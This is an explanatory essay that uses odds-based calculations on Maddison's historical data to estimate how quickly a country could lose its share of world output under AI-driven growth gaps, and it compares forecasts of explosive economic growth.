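# Rescaling the Great Divergence to AI-era growth rates: how fast shares of output could be lost

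## The historical share loss and the question it raises about AI

The Great Divergence is the process by which western Europe, and later North America, became far richer than the rest of the world after industrialisation began in Britain. Kenneth Pomeranz's 2000 book of that title popularised the term. According to the economic historians Broadberry, Guan and Li, Pomeranz argued that Europe and Asia had differed much less in economic performance than scholars once thought, allowing for regional differences within each continent.

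Historians disagree about when the divergence began. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, puts the start at about 1800, because earlier bursts of growth in Europe had all faded. Income per head in Holland rose by about 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, but two centuries later it was only about 4% higher. Other historians read the same national accounts as evidence of a slow European ascent going back to the late Middle Ages. This dispute is about income per head, but a country's share of world output also depends on its population. Angus Maddison, in *Chinese Economic Performance in the Long Run*, a 1998 study for the OECD, estimated that China's total output grew faster than Europe's in the eighteenth century, because its population nearly tripled while income per head stayed flat. China's share of world output was rising until about 1820.

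On Maddison's estimates, China's share of world output fell from about a third in 1820 to about a twentieth in 1952. India's fell from roughly a sixth to under 4%, in a decline that had started earlier, in the eighteenth century. Together the two countries went from nearly half of world output to about 9%. The income gap between countries also widened. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. The evidence for dates this early is thin, and some economic historians think the Chinese records are too weak to support any figures. But even if the starting shares were wrong by several percentage points, the fall would still be of similar size.

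A rather small difference in growth caused this loss of share. Other economies grew one to two percentage points a year faster than China and India for well over a century.

### Shares and levels

A country's share of world output can fall even as the level of its own output rises. China's output was about a third larger in 1952 than in 1820, and India's had doubled, but world output had grown roughly eightfold, so both countries' shares fell. The European Union has had a milder decline. Its share fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, though its economy grew in most of those years, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper.

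Economies that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of their combined output, however fast they grow. Suppose two economies each produce 100 units a year. If both grow at 3% a year, each will produce 438 units after fifty years and still have half the total. If both grow at 30%, they will produce far more, but each will still have half. Tom Davidson makes this point about real countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He notes that if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will remain eight times the size.

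If one economy, the leader, grows at 3% a year and the other, the laggard, at 1%, the growth gap (the leader's annual rate minus the laggard's) is two percentage points.

| Years passed | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Laggard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 438 | 164 | 27% |
| 100 | 1,922 | 270 | 12% |
| 150 | 8,425 | 445 | 5% |

The laggard ends up producing more than four times what it produced at the start, and it has a twentieth of the total.

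Such a small gap in growth rates has a large effect because growth compounds. If the leader and the laggard start with equal output, the leader's is about 2% larger after one year, and the ratio between them keeps growing at that rate. It doubles roughly every thirty-five years, so after 150 years the leader's output is nineteen times the laggard's, compared with about four times if growth didn't compound. A burst of growth that fades after a few decades, as Holland's did, ends too soon to produce a ratio anywhere near that large.

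Fast growth therefore doesn't reduce any economy's share of output if all economies grow at the same rate. We can't predict who will lose share just from a forecast that AI will make the world economy grow quickly, because that depends on how much growth rates differ between economies.

### Explosive growth and the claim about AI

In the literature on AI, explosive growth usually means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, which would double it in a little over two and a half years. In recent history, countries have taken roughly thirty years to double their output. The case for expecting explosive growth is that AI could remove a limit that labour places on growth. An economy can use part of its output to build more machines but not more workers, so each additional machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less than the one before. Machines able to do most human work would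 lift that limit, because output could be used to build more of them, and they would produce more output for building still more. Davidson thinks this loop would make the growth rate rise over time, though he acknowledges that most economists expect no great acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson, whose 2001 paper the Council of Economic Advisers cites, arrived at growth of 45% a year for an economy in which machines can do every human task. The Council's other forecasts assume that AI replaces human labour only in part and predict a one-off rise in the level of output. Even the highest of them (45% over ten years) works out at less than four percentage points a year.

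If the explosive forecasts are right about one economy while another grows much as it does today, the gap between their growth rates would be 20, 50 or 100 percentage points, compared with the one or two that China and India faced. The claim examined here is that, with gaps that large, a loss of share that took about 150 years would take years or months.

The crudest estimate multiplies the gap in growth rates by the number of years it lasts. A gap of 1.5 percentage points sustained for 150 years gives 225. A gap of 20 points would reach the same total in about eleven years, and a gap of 100 points in a little over two. These figures make the claim worth taking seriously, but they also make "months" look like a stretch. Because this method adds growth rates over time when they actually compound, its error is small at two points and large at a hundred, so a proper calculation has to account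 for compounding.

The conclusion depends at least as much on the initial assumption as on the arithmetic. Explosive growth may never come, or it may come to most countries at about the same time, in which case they would all grow a great deal without much of a gap opening between them.

Recent writers have linked AI to the Great Divergence for different purposes. In a Forethought essay from August 2025 that does not use the term, Davidson took Britain's rise during the industrial revolution as a precedent and asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. In *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025), UNDP warned that slow adoption of AI in many countries, together with high exposure to its disruptions, could widen inequality between nations. In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would bring a second divergence,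 and used the question to introduce its case for keeping the United States ahead.

The two official bodies consider much smaller growth gaps than Davidson does. The Council excludes machines with fully human abilities from its analysis. In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), a press release for its report, UNDP estimates that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. China and India lost their place in the world economy through a growth gap of about that size, but the loss took generations.

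### Why a share might matter to those who grow richer

The laggard in the table is more than four times richer in total than it was, but its loss of share can still matter because some of what output buys depends on how much others have. If output mattered only for what people can consume, the laggard might have no grounds for complaint.

Bargaining power is the clearest case. A party to a negotiation can get better terms when it has less to lose by walking away, and a large economy usually has less to lose than a small one. Davidson argues that if growth rates rise with the size of an economy, a country with more than half of world output could cut off trade and still outgrow everyone else combined. Even if the rupture cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, the shares would be unchanged and the larger side would grow faster once growth resumed. The country could therefore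 refuse any trade deal that threatened its lead. Davidson thinks the United States might reach more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would take the American share from about 25% to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives roughly his figure; the share itself cannot rise eightfold from 25%.) He calls the essay speculative, and he doubts that a leader could easily stop other countries from copying its technology.

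The second worry is security. A country funds its soldiers, weapons and research from its output, so one that falls far behind can become unable to match a rival's forces even while its own budget grows. Davidson uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage great enough to let one party dominate the world completely, and suggests that a country might gain one through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

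Nineteenth-century China shows what a lack of influence over rules can look like. After Britain won the war of 1840–42, the settlement opened five Chinese ports, gave British consuls jurisdiction over British residents there, and bound China to moderate tariffs. France and the United States obtained similar terms within two years. By Maddison's count, nineteen foreign nations eventually held such privileges, and there were 92 treaty ports by 1917. From 1861 a British official, Sir Robert Hart, ran the customs inspectorate that monitored China's commitment to low tariffs. After defeating China in 1895, Japan imposed an indemnity equal to a third of Japan's annual output, and China had to borrow abroad to pay it.

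China's military weakness helped cause its loss of share, though, as well as resulting from it. In 1820 its economy was larger than that of all Europe outside Russia and Turkey, and on Maddison's estimates it remained the largest in the world until the 1890s, so China still had the largest economy when it lost the first of these wars. Maddison points to neglected coastal defences, an almost total lack of warships and modern artillery, and a state whose finances were too weak to mobilise the country's output. He also counts the foreign intrusions, along with rebellion and civil war, among the reasons China grew so slowly afterwards.

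A country's share of world output is therefore a rough guide to its power, and sometimes lags behind it. A country with a large lead in a decisive technology could dictate terms to others well before output shares changed. Over longer periods, output and power are more closely linked because a state can tax only what its economy produces, which is reason enough to ask how fast a country could lose its share.

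The calculation starts with how many times more the rest of the world grew than China and India did historically, and how long the same multiple would take with a larger gap in growth rates. It then needs a growth gap for the AI era, which means choosing among very different forecasts of how fast a leading economy could grow. The result has to be corrected for the years before a laggard puts the leader's technology to use, and for gaps that widen, narrow or end. The same arithmetic can then be applied to owners of capital instead of countries. The historical comparison itself is examined last, including whether those who lose share still gain in absolute terms and whether societies would have time to respond.

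## Calculating the rescaled time

The rescaled time is how long a historical loss of share would take at a different growth gap. To calculate it, we need a measure of the loss that compounds as growth does. Percentage points of share don't compound this way. In the example of two economies growing at 3% and 1% a year, the slower economy's share of their combined output fell by 23 points in the first fifty years, 15 in the next fifty and 7 in the fifty after that, although neither growth rate changed.

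### The odds of a share

The odds of a share s are s/(1 − s), the share divided by the rest. A country with a third of world output has odds of 0.5, because it produces half as much as everyone else together. Odds are easier to work with than shares because they compare the laggard's output directly with the leader's, rather than with a total that includes both.

Write g for the leader's annual growth rate and h for the laggard's. Each year the laggard's output grows by a factor of 1 + h and the leader's by a factor of 1 + g, so the odds after t years are:

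odds after t years = starting odds × ((1 + h)/(1 + g))^t

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the repeated multiplication into repeated subtraction:

ln(odds after t years) = ln(starting odds) − t × (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h))

The last bracket is the compounding gap, the difference between the logarithms of the two annual growth factors. If both growth rates are constant, the compounding gap is constant too, so the logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount every year and forms a straight line when plotted against time.

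The starting odds divided by the final odds give the relative growth factor, which is how many times more the leader has grown than the laggard. Rearranging the last equation gives the time:

time = ln(relative growth factor) / compounding gap

The earlier example is a quick check. The laggard started with half of output, or odds of 1 to 1, and ended with 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The relative growth factor is therefore 19, and its natural logarithm is 2.94. The compounding gap between 3% and 1% growth is ln(1.03/1.01), or 0.0196. Dividing 2.94 by 0.0196 gives 150 years, which matches the example.

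Each year, a country's share of world output, s, falls by roughly the compounding gap multiplied by s(1 − s). This product is largest when the share is one half and shrinks towards zero as the share does. With a compounding gap of 1.8% a year, a country with a third of world output loses about 0.4 percentage points a year, and a country with a twentieth loses less than 0.1. A country whose small share seems to have stabilised may therefore still be falling behind as quickly as before.

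### Reading the gap from Maddison's figures

Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimated the output of China, India and the world for 1820, 1870, 1913 and 1950. He valued output at 1990 prices, adjusted for differences in price levels between countries. By these estimates, China produced 32.9% of world output in 1820, 17.1% in 1870, 8.8% in 1913 and 4.5% in 1950.

China's odds were 0.490 in 1820 and 0.0471 in 1950. Dividing the first by the second gives a relative growth factor of 10.4. Output levels give the same factor, since the rest of the world produced 10.9 times as much in 1950 as in 1820 and China produced 1.05 times as much. The natural logarithm of 10.4 is 2.34, and dividing it by 130 years gives a compounding gap of 1.8% a year.

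This is an average, so it could hide a sudden collapse followed by decades of stability. We can check for this using the figures for 1870 and 1913.

| Period | China's growth per year | Rest of the world's growth per year | China's compounding gap | India's compounding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | −0.37% | 1.37% | 1.74% | 0.65% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.56% | 2.34% | 1.75% | 1.24% |
| 1913–1950 | −0.02% | 1.95% | 1.95% | 1.67% |
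| 1820–1950 | 0.04% | 1.85% | 1.80% | 1.14% |

The gap between China's growth and the rest of the world's was remarkably steady, though the reasons changed over time. Before 1870, China's economy shrank while the rest of the world grew slowly. Between 1870 and 1913, China's economy grew, but growth elsewhere sped up even more. After 1913, growth slowed in both. A straight line fits the logarithm of the odds well at all four dates, so the constant-gap formula describes China's case fairly well.

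The "rest of the world" column excludes China because including it would understate the gap in growth rates. Maddison's growth rate for the whole world between 1820 and 1870 is 0.93% a year, which is 1.3 points above China's −0.37%. The actual gap between China and the rest of the world is about 1.7 points. The whole-world comparison gives a smaller gap because China made up a third of the world economy in 1820.

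India's share fell from 16.0% in 1820 to 12.1% in 1870, 7.5% in 1913 and 4.2% in 1950. That is a relative growth factor of 4.4 and an average compounding gap of 1.1% a year, but the gap more than doubled between the first period and the last. It was smaller at first partly because the rest of the world includes China, whose decline held down the group's overall growth. With China excluded from the comparison, India's gap between 1820 and 1870 was about 1.2% a year instead of 0.65%, and it still rose afterwards.

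The uneven growth gap doesn't affect the calculation, because the relative growth factor depends only on the odds at the start and at the end. But the gap was close to the average of 1.1% a year in hardly any period of India's history.

For China and India together, the share fell from 48.9% to 8.7%, which gives a relative growth factor of 10.1. This is almost the same as the factor for China alone, even though the combined share started much higher.

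### Rescaled times at gaps of 20, 50 and 100 points

To rescale the loss, we keep the relative growth factor and replace the compounding gap. The simplest case is a laggard that doesn't grow, which is close to China's record between 1820 and 1950. If the leader grows at 20% a year, the compounding gap is ln(1.2), or 0.182. Dividing 2.34 by 0.182 gives 12.8 years. The compounding gap is 0.405 at 50% growth and 0.693 at 100%.

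| Historical loss | Relative growth factor | 20-point gap | 50-point gap | 100-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1820–1950 | 10.4 | 12.8 years | 5.8 years | 3.4 years |
| India, 1820–1950 | 4.4 | 8.1 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |
| China and India together, 1820–1950 | 10.1 | 12.7 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |
| India, 1700–1950 | 7.4 | 11.0 years | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |

So a loss that took China 130 years would take between three and thirteen years if gaps of this size ever opened and lasted. The last row follows India's decline from 1700, when Maddison put its share at 24.4%. India's loss took 250 years, almost twice as long as China's, but its rescaled time is shorter. At a given new gap, the rescaled time depends only on the size of the loss, not on how long it originally took.

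The early figures are rough. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) describes much of Maddison's long-run dataset as guesswork or "controlled conjectures", although the figures it uses for the 1820s imply the same Chinese income per head as his, about $600. At a 20-point gap, the rescaled time would be 11.6 years if China's share in 1820 was 28%, or 14.1 years if it was 38%, instead of 12.8.

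Errors in the output estimates change the rescaled time only slightly because the formula uses the logarithm of the relative growth factor. Suppose Maddison's figure for China's output in 1820 was only half the true one. China's income per head would then have equalled western Europe's, which is a stronger claim than Pomeranz's, who argued for parity only in the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region. The correction would double China's starting odds, so the leader's output would have to double relative to China's one more time to offset it. With a 100-point gap in growth rates, that takes one extra year.

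The rescaled time is more sensitive to the final share than to the starting share, because a percentage point is a much larger part of a small number. Raising China's 1950 share from 4.5% to 5.5% shortens the time at a 20-point gap by more than a year, about as much as taking five points off the 1820 share. The final year matters for the same reason. China's output recovered quickly after 1950, and ending the calculation in 1952 would give 12.2 years at the same gap.

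The answer also changes a little if the laggard grows at an ordinary rate. If the laggard grows at 3% a year and the leader at 23%, 53% or 103%, China's loss takes 13.2, 5.9 or 3.5 years, respectively.

A larger correction applies if only one country pulls ahead. The formula assumes that the whole rest of the world grows at the faster rate. Suppose instead that one country starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its output every year, while all other countries stand still. A laggard that starts with China's 32.9% would then take 4.7 years to fall to 4.5%, instead of 3.4. If the leading country grew at 20% a year, the same fall would take 17.9 years instead of 12.8. The fall takes longer because the other stagnant economies start with more than two fifths of world output, and the leader has to outgrow them as well before the laggard's share becomes small.

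### Why a complete loss takes years

The rescaled times don't support the claim that shares could be lost in months. For a loss as large as China's to happen within a year, the ratio of the leader's output to the laggard's would have to rise 10.4-fold in that year. If the laggard doesn't grow, the leader would have to grow by about 940%, more than nine times the largest gap in the table. A loss within six months would require growth at an annual rate of more than 10,000%.

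It may be easier to count doublings. A factor of 10.4 is about 3.4 doublings of the leader's output relative to the laggard's. At a 100-point gap each doubling takes a year, so the loss takes 3.4 years. If each doubling took a month, the loss would take 3.4 months. Tom Davidson argues in his Forethought essay that output could eventually double in weeks, at the limits of technology. Growth gaps of 20 to 100 points produce much slower doublings than that.

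Partial losses are different because a large share loses percentage points fastest at the beginning. If a laggard starts with 32.9% of output and doesn't grow while the leader doubles every year, its share falls to 19.7% after one year, 10.9% after two, 5.8% after three and 3.0% after four. More than half of the total fall in percentage points happens in the first eighteen months.

| Fall in share | Relative growth factor | 20-point gap | 50-point gap | 100-point gap |
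|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 32.9% to 27.9% | 1.27 | 16 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| From 32.9% to 22.9% | 1.65 | 33 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| From 32.9% to 16.4% | 2.49 | 60 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| From 32.9% to 4.5% | 10.4 | 154 months | 69 months | 41 months |

Halving the share, the third row, takes about 16 months at a 100-point gap. Only the first two rows can fairly be described as taking "months". Losing five percentage points of world output in four months would be very fast by historical standards, since China took more than a decade to lose that much after 1820. But the laggard would still have more than a quarter of world output, which is far more than a twentieth.

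### Percentage points, continuous rates and shares

The time depends on both growth rates, not just the gap between them in percentage points. If the leader grows at 20% and the laggard doesn't grow, the ratio of the leader's output to the laggard's rises by 20% a year. If the leader grows at 70% and the laggard at 50%, the gap is still 20 points, but the ratio rises by only 13% a year, because 1.7/1.5 is 1.13. China's loss would then take 18.7 years instead of 12.8. With growth of 100% against 80%, it would take 22 years.

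If AI makes growth very fast everywhere and one side leads by 20 points, the other side therefore loses share more slowly than it would if it were stagnant and trailed by the same 20 points. At historical growth rates the difference is small enough to miss. Growth rates of 3% and 1% give a time within a few per cent of that for 2% and zero. A forecast of the gap needs to include at least one of the two growth rates.

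Confusing annual and continuous growth rates causes larger errors as growth gets faster. Output growing at an annual rate of 100% doubles in a year, but at a continuous rate of 100% it reaches 2.72 times its starting level, because the growth compounds at every moment. An annual rate of 100% is the same as a continuous rate of 69%, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

The compounding gap is a difference between continuous rates. If annual rates are put into the formula unconverted, dividing 2.34 by 0.2, 0.5 and 1 gives 11.7, 4.7 and 2.3 years, but the correct times are 12.8, 5.8 and 3.4. The error always makes the loss look faster than it would be, by about 9% at a 20-point gap and about 31% at a 100-point gap. The earlier crude estimate contains the same mistake.

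Testing the shortcut on the historical record won't expose the problem, because the two measures nearly match there. Between 1820 and 1950, the gap between China's annual growth rate and everyone else's was 1.82 percentage points, and the compounding gap was 1.80%. However, if a forecast states a continuous rate of 100%, 2.3 years is the right answer, so it matters which kind of rate a growth model uses.

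The third mistake is to use the ratio of shares instead of the ratio of odds. China's share in 1820 was 7.3 times its share in 1950, but using 7.3 as the relative growth factor gives 10.9 years at a 20-point gap, which is two years too few. The correct factor is larger because the leader started with only two thirds of total output. Likewise, halving the share from 32.9% takes a relative growth factor of 2.5, not 2.

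For very small shares, the share and its odds are nearly equal. A share of 1%, for example, has odds of 0.0101. The difference is large for a country that already has a large part of world output, and if its share is growing, calculating with shares instead of odds can give a result above 100%.

### Davidson's comparison of Britain and the United States

Davidson's estimate that a rise like Britain's would give the United States about 70% of world output depends on whether one scales shares or odds, and his footnotes in the Forethought essay show that he scaled the odds. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is 1 to 3. Multiplying the American side by eight makes it 8 to 3, which gives the United States 8/11 of the total, or about 73% (he writes 72%). For China, he starts from a ratio of 1 to 4 and gets two thirds of world output.

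However, he took the multiple of eight from shares rather than odds. In another footnote, he says Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Britain's odds therefore rose by a factor of 8.6, which would bring the United States' share to 74%. The inconsistency makes little difference because Britain's shares were so small.

His choice of dates matters much more. He says the eightfold rise happened during the industrial revolution, but he counts from 1500, more than two centuries before it began. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* gives the United Kingdom 1.1% of world output in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870, its highest share in any of Maddison's benchmark years. Much of the rise therefore happened before industrialisation. If we apply the increase in Britain's odds to an American share of 25%, the result depends heavily on the starting year.

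| Period of Britain's rise | Increase in Britain's odds | Resulting American share |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 8.6 times | 74% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3 times | 53% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8 times | 38% |

A rise like Britain's would give the United States just over half of world output if measured from 1700, but well under half if measured from 1820. Davidson's argument about outgrowing everyone else requires half. The British precedent therefore supports a majority share less strongly than the figure of "about 70%" implies, although Davidson offers the precedent only as an illustration, and the American lead in AI might be larger or smaller than Britain's lead in industry.

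The result also depends on how one measures the American economy today. Maddison valued output at common prices and put the American share at 21.4% in 2001. An eightfold increase in the odds would raise that share to 69%, and the 3.3-fold increase since 1700 would raise it to 48%.

The formula also gives the time a rise in share would take, with the final odds divided by the starting odds. Britain's odds grew about eightfold over roughly four centuries, which means its economy grew little more than 0.5% a year faster than the rest of the world's. If the United States grew at 20%, 50% or 100% a year and no other economy grew at all, its odds would increase eightfold in 11.4, 5.1 or 3.0 years. Going from 25% to 50% of world output requires only a threefold increase, from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 1 to 1, which would take 6.0 years at 20%, 2.7 years at 50% and about 19 months at 100%.

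## Choosing a growth gap for the AI era

Growth rates of 20%, 50% or 100% a year come from economic models in which machines can do nearly all human work, including making more machines. Nobody has observed such an economy, so the figures depend on what each economist assumes about how cheaply and how soon machines could replace workers, and what would stay scarce afterwards. The figures also describe a whole economy, usually the world's, so we can turn one into a growth gap only by also assuming that some countries would grow that fast and others wouldn't.

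### Machines that build machines

The simplest model treats machines and workers as interchangeable. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey that they revised in September 2025, write it as:

output = A × machines + B × workers

If we count output in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is the number that one worker can build. As machines multiply, the workers' part of output becomes negligible. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, then:

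growth rate = s × A − d

Suppose an economy reinvests 30% of its output and loses a tenth of its machines to wear each year. If each machine can build one new machine a year, the economy grows at 20% a year. If each can build two, it grows at 50%, and growth of 100% requires each to build nearly four.

Rich countries have so far relied on technology that makes workers more productive, and that technology has advanced at about 2% a year. Once machines can work alone, the most profitable research is into better machines. A would then probably rise, and the growth rate would rise with it. Economists call this accelerating, or superexponential, growth. For example, the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

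Land, energy and minerals are harder to multiply. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at below 5%. If that share stays fixed, growth in their model settles at the rate of technological progress divided by the resource share. With a resource share of 5%, an economy that now grows at 2% would grow at about 27% after full automation. With a share of 10%, it would grow at only about 13%. Growth would stop if an essential resource ran out, but they think that is a long way off, because humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

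### Where the high figures come from

Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts with a world economy growing at 4.3% a year. It gives labour a weight of 25% in production, computers 2% and other capital 50%, and assumes that the price of computing halves every two years. Once machines can fill any job, labour's weight passes to computers, so the falling price of computing affects 27% of production instead of 2%. Growth rises to 45%, and world output doubles every 18 months.

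Hanson's 45% is a continuous rate, equal to annual growth of 57%. The rate depends heavily on how fast the price of computing falls. If the price halved every four years instead of every two, his formula would give a continuous rate of about 25%. Hanson also cited his 1998 projection from long-run trends, in which the world economy would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025. That hasn't happened, though he warned that the date was very uncertain.

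Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether growth could plausibly reach the usual threshold of 30% a year by 2100, but didn't forecast that it would. His main argument was historical. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. World growth passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year. AI systems that could do research would restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more of them. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

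Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how cheap an artificial worker would have to be. Even if technology stood still, they calculated, growth would exceed 30% a year as long as a system that could replace an average American worker cost no more than:

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost at about $15,000, from the price of computing hardware and a rough figure for how much computation the brain does. At that price a saving rate of 20% would be enough, which is normal for a Western country. If the system cost $30,000, the economy would have to save about a third of its output, and at $150,000, all of it. The calculation assumes that AI software will be as efficient as the brain. After weighing nine objections, including regulation and shortages of energy and land, they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive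 growth this century at about even.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) followed the economy through the transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) instead of comparing the periods before and after it. As Korinek explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), these scenarios assume a limit on how complex human tasks can be, so improving machines can eventually do all of them. The economy ends up growing at about 18% a year whether that takes twenty years or five, so faster automation makes the boom start earlier without making the final rate much higher.

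Automating research has less certain effects than automating production. Ideas seem to get harder to find as technology advances, and by the estimates Trammell and Korinek use, automating research alone would raise long-run productivity growth only from a third to half of the population growth rate. The short-run effect could be much larger. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

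More recent work shows that explosive growth might require only modest automation outside research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research that help one another, in an economy where higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity, the date at which output in the model becomes infinite, follows within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would speed up until it met some limit that the model leaves out. It therefore gives no particular growth rate to use in the calculation.

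### The case for small effects

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve of them add 2.8 percentage points or less. The other two are Korinek and Suh's 18 points and a figure of 30 from GATE, a model that Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI built in 2025. Erdil has said that he doesn't expect growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years. The forecasters disagree more about whether to model machines that can do everything than about the size of one effect.

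The lowest estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, from 2024. As Cunningham summarises it, Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task saves 27% of its labour cost on average, and productivity rises by no more than 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

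Acemoglu's inputs date from 2023 and 2024, and AI systems have since become far more capable, so the 4.6% may well be too low. But raising it would still leave his result far from Hanson's. If firms automated every task in the economy with the same savings on each, the result would be a one-time gain of about 15%. His method adds up savings on existing tasks and doesn't include machines building more machines. It suits a decade of partial automation, which is what he set out to estimate, but it can't be used to estimate the effects of complete automation.

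The one-off gains in output that the Council of Economic Advisers collected range from about 1% to 45%, including 1.5% from the Penn Wharton Budget Model and 7% from Goldman Sachs. The Council's January table listed Hanson's 45% in the same column, with a note that his figure was a growth rate. A later version of the table, in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, moved the number out of the column. A one-off gain of 45% leaves output 1.45 times as large after ten years, whereas ten years of growth at Hanson's rate would make it ninety times as large.

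A one-off gain in output can't cause a loss of share like China's. Suppose AI raised the rest of the world's output by 45% and did nothing for a country with China's 1820 share. That country's share would fall from 32.9% to 25.3% and then stop falling.

Professional forecasters also expect much slower growth than the explosive-growth models imply. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how fast the economy would grow if AI progressed rapidly. The AI experts forecast roughly 5% a year in 2050, and the other two groups forecast less. If a leader grew at 5% and a laggard at 2%, the gap would be only about a percentage point wider than the one China faced.

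### Tasks that machines cannot do

The main theoretical argument against explosive growth is that output depends on many tasks, and the ones that improve slowly, which Jones (2026) calls weak links in *AI and Our Economic Future*, hold back the rest. If laboratory work and patient trials each take half the time needed to develop a drug, making laboratory work instant would only double the speed of development. Jones notes that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI could well speed up growth, but he expects most of the gain to come late, because he finds that the vast majority of weak links have to be removed first.

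Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They found that machines' productivity at any given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, and it accounts for around half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a discussion with the two economists.

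Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future vary widely, and they describe the numbers as preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by a blogger who heard Jones speak, reports that growth rises to 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

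Trammell and Korinek set out a model that can be used to calculate how much automation 20% growth would take if weak links matter. In the model, output requires a fixed range of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. When machines are plentiful, the human tasks limit output. Each time machines take over another task, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of each done.

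The growth rate then depends on how quickly the human tasks disappear and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far extra output from one task can make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is one half, output is proportional to the inverse square of the fraction of tasks that people still do, so halving that fraction quadruples output. Halving it only doubles output if the elasticity is zero, meaning that extra output from one task can't make up for any shortage of another.

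| Growth of output | Human tasks automated each year, elasticity of one half | Human tasks automated each year, elasticity of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 9% | 17% |
| 50% | 18% | 33% |
| 100% | 29% | 50% |

The percentages refer to the tasks that people still do at the start of each year. If automation were the only source of growth, raising growth from 2% to 20% would require machines to take over human tasks about nine times as fast as before. That would be an extraordinary change, but it is possible in the model.

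The two sides therefore disagree mostly about speed. Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors accept that bottlenecks exist, and find that growth still explodes if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace of automation from roughly the past seventy years of American data, when no machine could do general intellectual work. That record is the best evidence available on how automation affects growth, but it may be a poor guide to how fast AI could spread through the remaining tasks, particularly if AI does the research needed to automate them. However, some tasks may stay with people because the law requires it or customers prefer it, and better AI would do little to change that.

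### From world growth to a growth gap

World growth is an average of national growth rates, weighted by output, and very different growth gaps can produce the same average.

If the world grows at 30%, every country may be growing at 30%, with no gap between them. Or one country with a quarter of world output may be growing at 111% and all the others at 3%, which is a gap of 108 points. A large gap, and so a rapid loss of share, can also occur without explosive world growth. If the same country grows at 23% and the others at 3%, the gap is 20 points, but the world economy grows at only 8%.

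A gap of 20 points can open only if the parties differ in something that drives growth in the models. The most obvious case is a leader that automates almost everything while the laggard automates little, because it gets the technology late or can't afford it.

A gap could also open between two countries with the same technology. Suppose one country lets machines fill every job, while another, by law or custom, keeps a fifth of labour's original weight in production for people. In Hanson's model, the first economy doubles every 18 months and the second every 27. Their annual growth rates are about 57% and 36%, a gap of roughly 20 points. Because both economies grow fast, the compounding gap is only 14% a year, and a loss like China's would take about 17 years.

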